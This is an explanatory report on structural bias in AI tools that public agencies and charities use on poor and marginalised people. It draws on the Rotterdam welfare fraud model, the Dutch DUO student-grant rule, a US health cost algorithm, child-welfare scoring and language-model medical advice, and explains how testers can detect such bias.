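# Structural bias in AI tools for poor and marginalised people, and how to test for it

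## What is structural bias, and which AI tools does it affect?

Structural bias is a systematic disadvantage to a group that comes from how institutions, data and a tool interact, whether or not anyone intends it. This report covers AI tools that governments, charities and aid agencies use on people who depend on their services, such as software that picks benefit claims for a fraud check, ranks families by urgency, or answers a tenant's question about rent support. The organisation that uses a tool is the deployer, and it is often separate from the vendor that built the tool.

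### A benefit check in Rotterdam

Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman, lives on benefits in Hoek van Holland, part of the municipality of Rotterdam. In 2021 the city's fraud model selected her for investigation. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday, and by her account the case took more than five months to close. Investigators found no wrongdoing, either then or in an earlier investigation in 2015. Her story appears in Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), which came from a joint investigation by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports.

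In her case, Rotterdam used a scoring model, which gives each person a number used to rank, flag or match them. The city trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations of other people, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. That label was the target, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. The inputs were 315 details about each person, including age, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, which included comments on physical appearance. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model file for *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The model consists of 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about the person, whose results combine into a score between 0 and 1.

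The reporters built an interface for the model so that Ceelie could enter her own details. An imaginary average person scored 0.3483. Having no plan for finding work raised that to 0.4174, and twenty years at the same address lowered it to 0.3891. Changing the gender from male to female raised it to 0.5123. Her divorce and an adult son who does not live with her also raised the score, and she ended at 0.643, though none of these details is misconduct. The jump for gender was unusually large. Across the whole training set, Braun and colleagues found that switching gender alone moved the average score by only about 0.02. In a tree-based model, the effect of one answer depends on the others, so a list of inputs gives little idea of how a particular person will score.

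A score affects someone only once a threshold is set, the score above which the tool flags a case. Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 recipients and treated the top tenth as high risk. In a typical year, it investigated about 1,000 recipients. Annemarie de Rotte, who directed the city's income department, said that human consultants always assessed the people flagged and decided whether to remove their benefits. In Ceelie's case, staff investigated for five months before making the right decision.

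### What makes a bias structural

The Dutch language requirement is probably the clearest example in the Rotterdam files. Benefit recipients in the Netherlands must reach a certain level of Dutch or risk losing money, so the city records who has passed. The model used those records as inputs, and it was almost twice as likely to flag people who had not passed as people who had. The requirement, the record-keeping and the model each had an ordinary administrative purpose, but together they directed investigators towards migrants. Rotterdam later conceded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy (a measurable stand-in) for migrant background.

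*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "systemic bias" for much the same thing. It traces this bias to institutional procedures that favour some groups and devalue others, and notes that a majority following existing rules can produce it without conscious prejudice. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) connects structural bias to the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, which often arises without anyone doing anything blameworthy.

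Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with it.

Statistical error is a fault of sampling or measurement, and it averages out over many cases only if it is random. Age was the most important input to Rotterdam's model, but the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have contained about 880. Adding more young people would fix that, but no amount of extra data would fix the language problem, because even a perfectly measured language test tracks migration. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can be very accurate on average while systematically disadvantaging a particular subgroup.

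A caseworker who wrote a harsher comment about a client's appearance because the client wore a headscarf would be showing individual prejudice, and the comment could become an input to the model. Braun and colleagues did not know whether any Rotterdam caseworker had done this. Dismissing that caseworker would remove the source of the prejudice, but the bias from the language requirement doesn't come from a person who could be dismissed.

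The law forbids discrimination on certain traits, such as age, race or disability, which are called protected characteristics. Schwartz and colleagues summarise US law as distinguishing between treating someone worse because of such a trait and applying a neutral rule that disproportionately harms people who share it. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights has found that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin, so in that case the structural bias is also unlawful. Poverty, however, is not among the grounds that Braun and colleagues list from the Dutch equal treatment act, which are race, gender, nationality, sexual orientation and marital status. In Rotterdam, recipients with money problems were more than twice as likely to be placed in the high-risk group as those without. A tool could pass a legal test based on such grounds and still send investigators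 mainly to the poorest recipients.

### What the harm consists of

Ceelie was wrongly investigated. Researchers class this, like a wrongful refusal, as allocative harm, which is the unfair distribution of resources, opportunities and, in this case, burdens. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, distinguishes allocative harm from two other kinds that matter for people in need.

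One is a service that works worse for some groups. The review cites speech recognition that got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Users who are misunderstood repeat themselves, change how they talk, or give up. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) applies the same idea to generative tools and counts the extra effort as a harm, even when the user eventually gets what they wanted.

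The other is demeaning treatment, in which a system presents a group as lower in status or less deserving of respect. Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more ads with the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. These ads don't deny anyone a benefit, so a test that only counts refusals will miss them.

One of these harms can also cause another. For example, poor service can lead to a lost payment if a telephone system misunderstands a claimant's accent and the claim lapses as a result.

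### The main kinds of tool

Fraud and risk scores, like Rotterdam's, rank people by how likely they are to have broken a rule or to come to harm. They are still being developed. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model to pick claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all decisions. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results by protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The report and the reply can both be true, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and need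 not be a fraud investigation, but the distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to produce bank statements.

Prioritising and matching systems decide who comes first or who goes where. Child protection agencies use them to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate, and employment services can use them to pair jobseekers with vacancies. The error to fear in these systems is often a score that is too low and leaves someone waiting, the opposite of the error in Ceelie's case.

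Eligibility checks compare an application with a programme's rules and with the records held about the applicant, then pass it, refuse it or ask for more information. They can exclude people without using a sophisticated model. In *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net*, an opinion piece about Connecticut, Scott (2026) notes that digital access requires a working phone, data, time and a language the system handles. Outside public agencies, landlords, employers and insurers also use automated decisions, according to *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) by the digital rights group EFF.

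Language-model assistants produce text, such as advice, translations and case summaries. Charities have adopted them readily. *Signals of Readiness* (Farley and Forster, 2025) describes Coach, a career guidance tool from the nonprofit CareerVillage, and Tarjimly, which helps refugees with translation and trained its language tools on examples from its own volunteer interpreters. These assistants usually have no score or threshold, so testers have to look for bias in what they tell different people.

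### Four outcomes of a flag

When a tool flags people, each case has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the tool flagged the person and whether there was anything to find. The table below illustrates these outcomes roughly, using figures from Rotterdam. Random checks there found some irregularity in about 21% of cases. The model's high-risk group was the top 10%. The city's own evaluation rated the model 50% better than random selection, interpreted here as 32 correct flags in 100 instead of 21.

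| Among 1,000 recipients | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregularity in the claim | 32 (correctly flagged) | 178 (missed) | 210 |
| No irregularity | 68 (wrongly flagged) | 722 (correctly left alone) | 790 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five rates follow from it:

- The **base rate** is the share of the group for whom the predicted outcome is true: 210 of 1,000, or 21%.
- The **flag rate** is the share of the group that the tool flags: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
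- **Precision** is the share of flagged people whom the tool flagged correctly: 32 of 100, or 32%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share flagged among people for whom the outcome is not true: 68 of 790, or about 9%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share missed among people for whom the outcome is true: 178 of 210, or about 85%.

Precision and the false positive rate are the measures people most often confuse. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this tool wrongly flags only 9% of honest claimants, even though two in three of its flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises as the base rate falls. If only 20 people in 1,000 had an irregularity and the tool kept the same error rates, it would correctly flag about 3 of them and wrongly flag about 84 others.

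Rotterdam's 21% base rate covers any "illegality", which can include failing to report a change in one's living situation, so it doesn't measure deliberate fraud alone. The city could estimate this rate only because it had checked some people at random. If it had investigated only flagged cases, it would not have found the 178 people the model missed.

Compared with picking 100 people by lottery, using the model finds 11 more irregularities and selects 11 fewer honest claimants. But the model's mistakes, unlike the lottery's 79, are not spread across all honest claimants. When Braun and colleagues gave everyone in the training data the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged them more than five times as often as when everyone had the traits of a single Dutch man. Some of that gap might reflect real differences in irregularities, but checking this would require a separate table for each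 group, and Rotterdam withheld the outcome labels needed to fill them in. Even with complete tables, groups with different base rates generally cannot match on all of these rates at once.

### Why the same error costs poor people more

Losing benefits does more harm than being wrongly blocked by an online shop, which takes up an afternoon of the customer's time. The Pulitzer Center article also describes Imane, a Rotterdam mother of three who lost her benefits for a month in 2019 after an investigation. She could pay only her rent, so she borrowed food from neighbours and asked her 16-year-old son to take a job. Stevens's *Risky business* reports that claimants in Britain flagged as a high fraud risk went without benefit for months; one MP said that 29 constituents had contacted her about suspended Universal Credit payments.

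Someone turned down by a bank can try another, but there is only one benefits office. Appeals take time and stamina. Oran, another Rotterdam recipient, fought from 2018 to 2021 over €6,000 that the city wanted to withhold. He won, but didn't learn from the process why the city had picked him. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 people who had been through Universal Credit reviews and concluded that there are significant questions about whether the scheme can keep its process fair. A deployer should be wary of treating few complaints as good news, because the people worst affected may be the least able to complain.

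The size of the penalty is a choice, and it can matter as much as the prediction. In Zhang and Hosoi's model of mortgage lending, paying on time raises a borrower's future chance of repaying by an amount *k*, and paying late lowers it by *c* times *k*. For a borrower whose chance of paying on time is *p*, the average change is *k*(*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)). Someone with a 60% chance of paying on time therefore gains on average when *c* = 1 but loses when *c* = 2, even though the loan and the prediction are the same. Zhang and Hosoi prove that under some conditions no choice of lending threshold narrows the gap between a richer and a poorer group, except by hurting the richer one without helping the poorer. The remaining option is to change *c*. For a benefits office, the equivalent would be to keep paying people while it checks them.

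### Compared with what?

It would be a mistake to judge any of these tools against a perfectly fair process, because the deployer does not have one. Farley and Forster argue that the useful question is how a tool compares with the bias already present in human decisions. In Rotterdam those decisions included "theme" investigations, in which staff selected, for example, single men in a certain neighbourhood. That is how the city came to investigate Oran. The model had given him a high score too, but it was people who chose his category. Rotterdam's Court of Audit criticised the city for never evaluating whether its algorithms were better than the human systems they replaced, so nobody can say whether the model made selection more or less fair. (Amsterdam later set out to build a fairer welfare model of its own.)

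Child protection offers better evidence. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which some staff worked alone and others saw an algorithm's output. Disparities were smaller among staff who saw the output. The study also calculated that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff working alone investigated, with no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm. An earlier study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that after a child welfare screening tool was launched, staff took up a slightly smaller share of reports about Black children and a slightly larger share of those about white children. This evidence is weaker because other changes over the same period could have caused the shift.

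So the comparison should cover at least staff alone, staff with the tool, and the tool alone. A tool can look biased when tested alone and still be an improvement on staff alone. This only partly excuses a biased tool, because caseworkers' prejudices differ and partly offset one another, while a single model applies the same pattern to all 30,000 recipients. Where the task is choosing whom to check, a deployer can also select people by lottery, as Rotterdam was doing in 2023 while it worked on a replacement.

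## How does bias enter tools that score or rank people?

In Rotterdam, much of the bias against migrants came from one set of inputs, the language records. Bias can also enter when people decide what the model should predict, whose records to train it on, where to set the threshold and which people to run it on. Fixing bias at one step usually leaves the other steps unchanged.

### Choosing the target

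Organisations rarely have a record of what they care about. A hospital wants to know who is ill, but its most complete records may be its bills. Model builders therefore have to use a recorded outcome as the target, and the gap between that outcome and what the organisation cares about can differ from group to group.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The tool automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of risk scores and flagged everyone else above the 55th percentile for doctors to consider. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. This was a reasonable choice, since sicker people cost more on average, and most of the industry did the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number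 of chronic illnesses, even though all of them had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to mistrust between Black patients and the health system. A model that predicted costs accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients.

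This tool would have passed an ordinary accuracy check. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995, so the predictions were about right for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validation would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured target. The researchers who examined the tool found the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the scores.

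In the study's best-known result, the researchers simulated a correction by swapping healthier white patients just above the 3% cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap and doesn't predict what a better model would achieve, although people often report it as if it did. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, attributes it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, the top 3% was 14.1% Black with cost as the target and 26.7% Black with active chronic conditions as the target. Part of the remaining gap may come from the inputs, which were still insurance claims and so recorded the care people had received.

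Even so, changing the target nearly doubled the share, with only a small loss in the model's ability to identify high-cost patients. The patients whom the illness model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the cost model. The manufacturer then tried a target that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process, and cut its measure of the bias by 84%. The doctors who made the final decisions had corrected much less of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, about the same as the 18.3% expected from a random choice among patients with similar scores.

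*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes a child-welfare model that is meant to find children whose rights are at risk. The model is part of a national alert system in a Latin American country and scores 3.9 million children, using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. It predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family. The auditors tested five candidate targets and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because it has no places, a judge decides otherwise, or the agency never hears of them.

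Predictability is probably a bad basis for choosing which outcome a tool should predict. An agency's own decisions follow habits, which makes them easier to predict than harm inside a home, so a developer who looks for the most predictable outcome will tend to choose the agency's decisions. According to the auditors, the model directs caseworkers to the children who most resemble those in past caseloads.

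Eticas, the auditing organisation both writers belong to, examined this model in 2019 and 2020. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, so outsiders cannot check the findings. Eticas had also publicly criticised the system before the audit began. The figures are still the most detailed available for a tool of this kind, and they are relevant to almost every later step.

### Who is in the records

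The child-welfare model rated children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as it did foreign children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard doubt that foreign children are safer. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so they are likely to be missing from the registers that feed the model. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the auditors had no independent measure of these children's risk.

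Whether a thin record helps or harms someone depends on the tool. A fraud model may not flag a person who barely appears in the files, but a tool that decides who gets help first puts the same person at the bottom of the list.

Records that hold too much about some people can also introduce bias. The child-welfare scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and Eticas concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. Poverty can harm children, so the higher scores may be partly accurate. But families who depend on public services also have more entries in public registers than families who pay for private services, which gives a model built on those registers more entries that could raise their scores.

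More data from the same registers would not fix either problem. The auditors recommend estimating the missing population separately, using evidence from outside the administrative files, such as what communities report.

### Whose cases anyone checked

A fraud office learns whether a claim was wrong only if it investigates that claim. Researchers call outcomes that are known only for some cases, as here, selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can know whether that person would have failed to appear. The same problem arises wherever an earlier decision screens people in or out.

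In a hypothetical example, a benefits office covers two districts, Eastside and Westside. In each, one claim in ten contains an error. For historical reasons, the office checks three times as many claims in Eastside as in Westside. It picks the claims at random within each district.

| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims that really contain an error | 1,000 | 1,000 |
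| Checks this year | 1,500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 150 | 50 |
| Errors on record per 1,000 claimants | 15 | 5 |
| Error rate among checked claims | 10% | 10% |
| Next year's checks, if shared out by errors on record | 1,500 | 500 |
| Next year's checks, if all go to the riskier district | 2,000 | 0 |

What a model learns from these records depends on how its builders treat the 18,000 people nobody checked. If the builders assume those people's claims had no errors, the model learns that living in Eastside triples the risk. If they train it only on the 2,000 checked claims, it correctly learns that the district makes no difference. But the second method works here only because the checks within each district were random. Real offices tend to check people who look suspicious. If staff in Westside acted only on strong tip-offs, they would find errors in far more than 10% of their checks, and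 Westside would look like the worse district.

Suppose the office uses the first model to plan its next round of checks. If it shares out checks in proportion to predicted risk, it sends 1,500 to Eastside again and finds 150 errors again, which it can take as proof that the model was right. The imbalance doesn't grow, but nothing corrects it. If the office instead sends every check to the riskier district, it finds 200 errors in Eastside and misses all 1,000 in Westside. Most fraud models are used more like this, because the office ranks people and checks the highest-ranked first.

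Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a general version of this result. They represent a police force's records as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and an officer goes to the neighbourhood of that colour. The ball goes back in, and if the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When the two neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to the first one is a random draw from a beta distribution, Beta(*n*₁, *n*₂), rather than half. Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of balls of each colour at the start. If the urn started with 150 balls for Eastside and 50 for the other neighbourhood, matching the errors in the example, Eastside's share would settle at about 75%, and almost always between 69% and 81%.

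If the true rates differ even slightly, say 11% and 10%, the share of visits to the higher-rate neighbourhood approaches 100% in the long run. With rates that close, the shift would be very slow, so a real office would be more likely to see a lasting imbalance than to end up sending every visit to one neighbourhood. Ensign and colleagues also show that including crimes reported by residents, which can come from places without patrols, weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. For a benefits office, the nearest equivalent would be tip-offs from the public, which reflect the prejudices of the people who make them.

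From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, looked for students who claimed the grant for living away from home while living with their parents. It gave more than 350,000 students a risk score and sent inspectors to some of their addresses. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 299,000 of these students, but had a checked outcome for only 3,179. *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (Erasmus Magazine, 2024) reports that staff selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students, and 1.8 times as often even among students with low risk scores.

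The agency's records did show more wrongly paid grants in this group. *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, by the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, attributes this mainly to over-inspection. A model trained on those records could easily have learned to treat the students inspectors visited most as the least honest. The recorded outcomes were also unreliable. According to Erasmus Magazine, DUO could take away a grant on the basis of a few conversations with neighbours, and it lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. All of this could happen without prejudiced inspectors. The Dutch statistics office noted that work instructions can have the same effect, such as a rule against visiting student housing, which would push visits towards students who live elsewhere.

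Retraining a model doesn't help if the new data come only from cases the old model selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model accepts only people with a certain trait, and all of them turn out well. The new data can't contradict the rule, so retraining raises the weight on that trait to the maximum allowed, and the accuracy figures can look good throughout. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy computed only on observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

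The known remedy is to keep some randomness in the selection. Ensign and colleagues note that an officer sent to a random neighbourhood each day would learn the true rates. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose a compromise in which insurers pick claims at random, but in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud. A claim rated at 20% is then twenty times as likely to be picked as one rated at 1%, but the second can still be picked. In their simulations, always taking the highest scores could leave a model permanently wrong, while the randomised version learned the true pattern. They conjecture the general conditions for this but have not proved them. After the scandal at DUO, the education minister suspended the algorithm and the agency began choosing home visits entirely at random, according to Times Higher Education's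 *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*.

### Inputs that stand in for a group

DUO's tool was a simple points rule that used no machine learning. It had three inputs, which were the student's type of education, their age, and the distance between their address and their parents'. Each input sounds sensible. For example, a student registered close to their parents' address could easily still be living with them. But students with a non-European migration background more often attend vocational courses and live near their parents, and the rule labelled them high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent.

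Holstege and colleagues show that the rule's risk ratings closely tracked students' origin. In a group of about 35,000 students, mostly in vocational education and living near their parents, the rule rated 50% as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In a group of about 56,000 university students, the figures were 3% and 10%. Combinations of inputs can reveal more about origin than single inputs. Young students in general were less likely to have a non-European background, but students with this background were strongly overrepresented among those aged 15 to 18 who lived within a kilometre of their parents.

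Builders also introduce bias through what they choose to measure. The child-welfare model has 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers. Children whose files held information about the mother were twice as likely to get a high-risk rating, while those whose files held information about the father were much less likely to get one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard interpret this as a built-in assumption that danger to a child comes from the mother. Another variable is whether a relative has ever been through the child protection agency. Children with such a relative were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk rating, so one person's contact with the agency can affect the ratings of children throughout the family.

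A model can produce disparities even when it is "blind" to a protected characteristic. Disparities appeared in the US health tool, whose developers left out race, in the child-welfare model, whose developers left out indigenous status, and at DUO, which never recorded its students' origins. The child-welfare model gave indigenous children high-risk ratings about 1.3 times as often as other children.

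A standard result in statistics explains why. Suppose the recorded outcome *y* depends on an input *x* and on group membership *g*, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

*y* = β*x* + γ*g* + noise

If the builder deletes *g* and fits the model on *x* alone, the weight on *x* becomes β + γδ, where δ is the amount by which the share of group members rises with *x*. Suppose *x* is 1 for students who live near their parents, and group members make up 50% of those students and 10% of the others, so δ is 0.4. If extra inspections have added 5 percentage points to the group's recorded rate of abuse, deleting *g* adds 2 points to the predicted risk of everyone who lives near their parents. Group members still get higher risk scores on average, and so do non-members who live near their parents. Deleting *g* fully removes the bias only when δ is zero, meaning that the remaining inputs carry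 no information about the group, which is very unlikely with 280 inputs drawn from government files.

Leaving out data on group membership also makes bias harder to detect. DUO held no data on origin, and its rule had run for more than ten years before journalists exposed the pattern in 2023. Times Higher Education reports that they surveyed more than 80 lawyers about students accused of fraud. The statistics office did not provide figures by migration background until 2024. For the child-welfare model, the auditors recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, not as an input. Equal results for each group don't rule out bias either. Ferrara points out that a model can penalise a group through one input and favour it through another, so that the totals match while individual members are still treated differently.

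### Setting the threshold

The child-welfare system suggests an alert for children in the top 5% of scores. Its main quality measure was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94. This means that, given one random child whom the agency separated from the family and one whom it did not, the model scores the separated child higher 94% of the time. But AUC measures only ranking, regardless of the threshold for an alert. At the threshold the system uses, the model detected 73% of the children who were later separated.

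Separation is rare, at roughly 3 in every 1,000 children. The audit's published summary gives no precision figure, but the other numbers imply one. The following is the writer's own calculation, for 100,000 children:

- The agency will separate 300 of them from their families.
- The system flags the top 5%, which is 5,000 children.
- It detects 73% of the 300, which is 219 children, and misses 81.
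- The other 4,781 flagged children are never separated.
- Precision is therefore 219 out of 5,000, or about 4%.

Flagging the same number of children at random would find about 15 of the 300, so the model is far better than chance. But about 22 of every 23 flags are for children who won't be separated. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare separation is, while precision falls as separation becomes rarer, as in the Rotterdam example. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's explanation, that rarity inflates the 0.94, is less exact. A caseworker who hears "94% accurate" could both trust a flag too much and worry too little about a child without one.

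The harm from a precision of 4% depends on what happens after a flag. Many of the 4,781 may need support, since separation was a poor measure of harm, and offering their families help could do some good. But if a flag starts an investigation, thousands of families will face one needlessly, and they will be disproportionately poor because the scores track poverty.

A single threshold can also work better for one group than another. Eticas audited Robot Laura, a tool that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is deteriorating. The tool predicts death much more often than it happens (for 31.2% of men, when 17.4% died), which keeps the share of missed cases down to 5 or 6%. But among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of its warnings were right for men and only 39% for women, and it missed a disproportionate share of the women who died. The data came from 2,874 records at one hospital, probably with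 few deaths among young patients, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Moving the threshold would not solve this by itself, because a lower one would miss fewer young women but produce even more false warnings about them.

### People the model never saw

A tool can be fair to the people it was built for but unfair when an organisation uses it on others. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, called this emergent bias. One of their examples is a cash machine with written instructions, installed in a neighbourhood where most people can't read.

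The child-welfare developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children without information about their parents, from both training and testing, but the system still scores them every month. Eticas computed its disparity figures on the test data, so the figures don't cover these children, and nobody knows how well the model works for them. Some children without parental information may be in particular danger, and a model with 55 variables about mothers and fathers has little information about them. A deployer can check for this problem without statistics by comparing the list of people the tool scores with the rules for who entered the training data.

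### When the difference is real

Some disparities reflect real differences in need or risk, and a tool that ignored them would do its job worse. Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that the ninefold figure for relatives known to the agency may partly reflect danger that does run in families. Students who live near their parents may misuse the grant more often. Equal scores can be as misleading as unequal ones. In the US health tool, Black patients were sicker, but the cost target hid this difference.

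Random checks are the most direct way to tell whether a difference is real or an artefact of how claims were checked. In the two-district example, the office could check 500 randomly chosen claims in each district, using the same standard of proof. If the error rates are close, the gap in the old records came from the checking. With samples that size, a true gap of less than about four percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

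Where random checks are impossible or cruel, as with taking children from their families, an independent measure of need can partly replace them. Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests, because a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on how much an insurer spent. A child-welfare agency might use a household survey that includes families it has never dealt with. Testers can then check whether people from different groups with the same score have the same level of need.

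A third approach is to compare people who are alike in every relevant respect and see whether their group still makes a difference. Ferrara proposes a statistical test of this kind for rankings whose inner workings are hidden. The weakness of this approach is that the auditor must choose which respects are relevant. If an auditor adjusts for earlier contact with the child protection agency, and the agency has always investigated poor families more, the adjustment will hide the bias the auditor was looking for. The approach is safest when the auditor adjusts for facts that the institution did not produce.

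Even a real difference doesn't automatically justify using an input. Holstege and colleagues summarise EU law as allowing indirect discrimination only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. A deployer would therefore have to show that the input improves the selection and that no less harmful method would work. Holstege and colleagues describe DUO's rule as lacking justification. In October 2024 a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory control process was invalid, and the following month the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

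## How does bias enter chatbots and other language-model tools?

Unlike a scoring model, which uses a fixed list of facts about a person, a chatbot responds to whatever the person types. People's writing reveals their schooling, their first language and often the reason they need help, even when none of this is relevant to the question. The chatbot can then show bias by giving different advice or less accurate answers, refusing to answer, or using a condescending tone.

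Bias can enter a chatbot at each step of its training and use, and later steps rarely correct earlier mistakes. Developers first train the language model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then on example answers and human ratings. When a tenant phones a council's assistant to ask about rent support, speech recognition turns her voice into text, and translation software may turn that text into English. A search tool then fetches council documents that seem relevant, and the language model writes a reply.

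### Associations in the training text

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, and in doing so picks up the patterns in the text, including both medical knowledge and prejudice. If articles that mention homelessness often mention psychiatric illness too, the word "homeless" in a patient's notes makes the model more likely to write about psychiatric assessment, even if the patient came in with a sprained ankle. Even accurate, unprejudiced reporting about a group can affect advice to one of its members in this way.

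Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details. Across more than 1.7 million responses, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income patients. They also recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or mental health evaluation more often for patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as the cases warranted.

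An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), reports figures for individual models. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment when the notes described the patient as unhoused than when they included no social description. Most other effects were much smaller. For example, one model's testing score rose by 7.4% for high-income patients, and another's urgency score rose by 3% for unhoused patients.

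The researchers say that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences of this size. A doctor could defend some of the differences, since mental illness is more common among homeless people and asking about it may be good practice. Some also gave marginalised patients more care, but unneeded psychiatric referrals could do harm, for instance if staff then put a physical complaint down to the patient's state of mind.

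The pattern also appears beyond emergency cases and in models from outside the United States. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found that models recommended mental health assessments more often for unhoused, low-income and unemployed patients with stomach and bowel complaints. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found biases by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance, but fewer by education. One of them, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often.

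### What human feedback leaves in place

After pretraining, developers train the model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Ratings work well against openly prejudiced statements, because a rater can recognise one by reading a single answer. Unequal treatment is harder to catch because it shows only across many answers to different people, and a rater normally compares answers to a single request.

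Suppose that, for a certain stomach pain, ordering a scan and waiting a week are both defensible. A model recommends the scan to 60% of high-income patients and 40% of low-income patients. Raters who check the answers one by one will find nothing wrong.

A common form of this training rewards high ratings and penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In theory, it ends with answer probabilities of

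π(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β)

Here π₀ is the probability of answer *y* to request *x* before this stage, *r* is the rating and β is the strength of the penalty. If the scan and the wait get the same rating, the last factor is the same for both and cancels out, so the 60%, the 40% and the gap all stay the same. To close the gap, the developer would have to compare answers across patients and penalise the difference directly.

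The best-known evidence for such a split between words and treatment is a 2024 paper by Hofmann and colleagues on African American dialect. According to Lukk's summary in *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models openly expressed positive attitudes about African Americans but made highly negative associations when dialect alone conveyed race. Human-feedback training appeared to widen the gap. It is less clear whether current models still behave this way, since most newer audits signal race through names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable differences by name but warn that their results may not apply to dialect.

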